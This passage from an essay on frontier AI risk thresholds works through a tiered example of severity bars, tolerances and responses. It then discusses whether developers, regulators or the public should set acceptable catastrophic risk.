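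The Frontier Model Forum describes a two-step system that many companies use. If a model reaches a dangerous capability, the company does a more thorough assessment and may add safeguards. It then applies a second threshold to decide whether the model, with any added safeguards, is safe enough to release or train further. The company can therefore respond in several ways, but only to risks above one high bar. It handles risks below that bar under its other policies.

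The example below uses three severity bars, invented tolerances, and the assumption that harm ten times as large is one tenth as likely (an α of 1 in the earlier model).

| Severity bar | Highest yearly chance before the response applies | Response | Chance of 50 or more deaths at which this happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths | 1 in 1,000 | Tell the regulator and monitor use | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5,000 deaths | 1 in 20,000 | Add safeguards before release | 1 in 200 |
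| 1 million deaths | 1 in 1 million | Stop development | 1 in 50 |

Suppose a model has a one-in-100 chance per year of causing at least 50 deaths. Its chance of causing 5,000 is one in 10,000, which is twice the tolerance, so the company has to add safeguards. Its chance of causing a million deaths is one in 2 million, so development can continue.

If the safeguards stop four out of five attacks, the chance of 5,000 deaths falls to one in 50,000 and the company can release the model. The chance of 50 deaths is still one in 500, so the company must keep the regulator informed and monitor use. A rule with only the first bar, and a ban as the response, would have blocked this model, while a rule with only the third would have let the company release it without safeguards.

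The order of the responses depends on how quickly harms become rarer as they get larger. If they became rarer as slowly as deaths in wars do, the company would have to stop development once the chance of 50 deaths reached about one in 7,000, long before it had to tell the regulator anything. Stopping can also come before reporting if the regulator makes the tolerance for a million deaths much stricter. The regulator could restore the early warning by requiring a report at a much lower chance of 50 deaths. A report takes little effort, so the regulator need not wait until the risk is unacceptable to require one.

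Righetti's virology coach would exceed all three limits at once. If at least half of the epidemics it made possible killed more than a million people, it would exceed the top tolerance more than 4,000 times over. Bars based on deaths therefore give little early warning of this danger. For biology, watching for small increases in capability makes more sense, as Raman and colleagues suggest.

### Who should choose?

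Developers know the most about their models, but they also earn money from releasing them and would suffer only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe at roughly 10–25%, while their companies continue to develop AI. In March 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about three of those percentage points.

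A company leader could believe, without contradiction, that the total risk is 20% and that their company reduces it. That might justify staying in the industry, but it doesn't give the company the authority to decide what risk everyone else should accept. Stelling and colleagues found almost no sign in the twelve policies that companies had sought outside guidance on how much risk to tolerate. Under OpenAI's policy, the company's leadership makes the final decision on how much risk to accept.

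If developers set the limit themselves, they should at least set it in advance. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company with a finished model has a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. Having already published a limit makes this harder, although the company could still produce a low estimate of the risk.

Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, as they do in aviation. In a survey of AI experts that Raman and colleagues cite, between 51% and 78% agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk. But regulators have interests too. They may be too cautious, because the public is more likely to blame them for a disaster than for a treatment that arrives late. Or they may be too lenient, if they fear that their country will fall behind in AI.

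National regulators also set the bar for people in other countries, who can't vote for them. Raman and colleagues note that damage a rich country could afford might be catastrophic for a poorer one. For example, $900 million of property damage is below California's bar, but it is roughly a third of the Gambia's annual GDP.

The public has the most at stake, since it would suffer most of the harm and receive most of the benefits. Even the Frontier Model Forum accepts that decisions about acceptable risk need public debate and can't rest on technical judgement alone. Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals for panels of different groups to advise on these limits. Their advice would depend on how the organisers put the question, as the answers did in the survey on Parfit's two wars.

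Another approach is to ask what an impartial decision-maker would accept. *The Economics of p(doom)* asks how high a probability of extinction a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster economic growth. This avoids the bias of any one company, but the answer depends heavily on how much the planner cares about future generations, which somebody still has to decide.

Elected governments have the best claim to decide, after consulting the public, how bad a catastrophe must be and what chance of it is acceptable, because these are questions about values. Working out the resulting capability limit is mostly a technical task, which developers could do first and independent evaluators could check. California has done only part of this, because it lets developers decide what chance is acceptable, and they have the most to gain from a high one.
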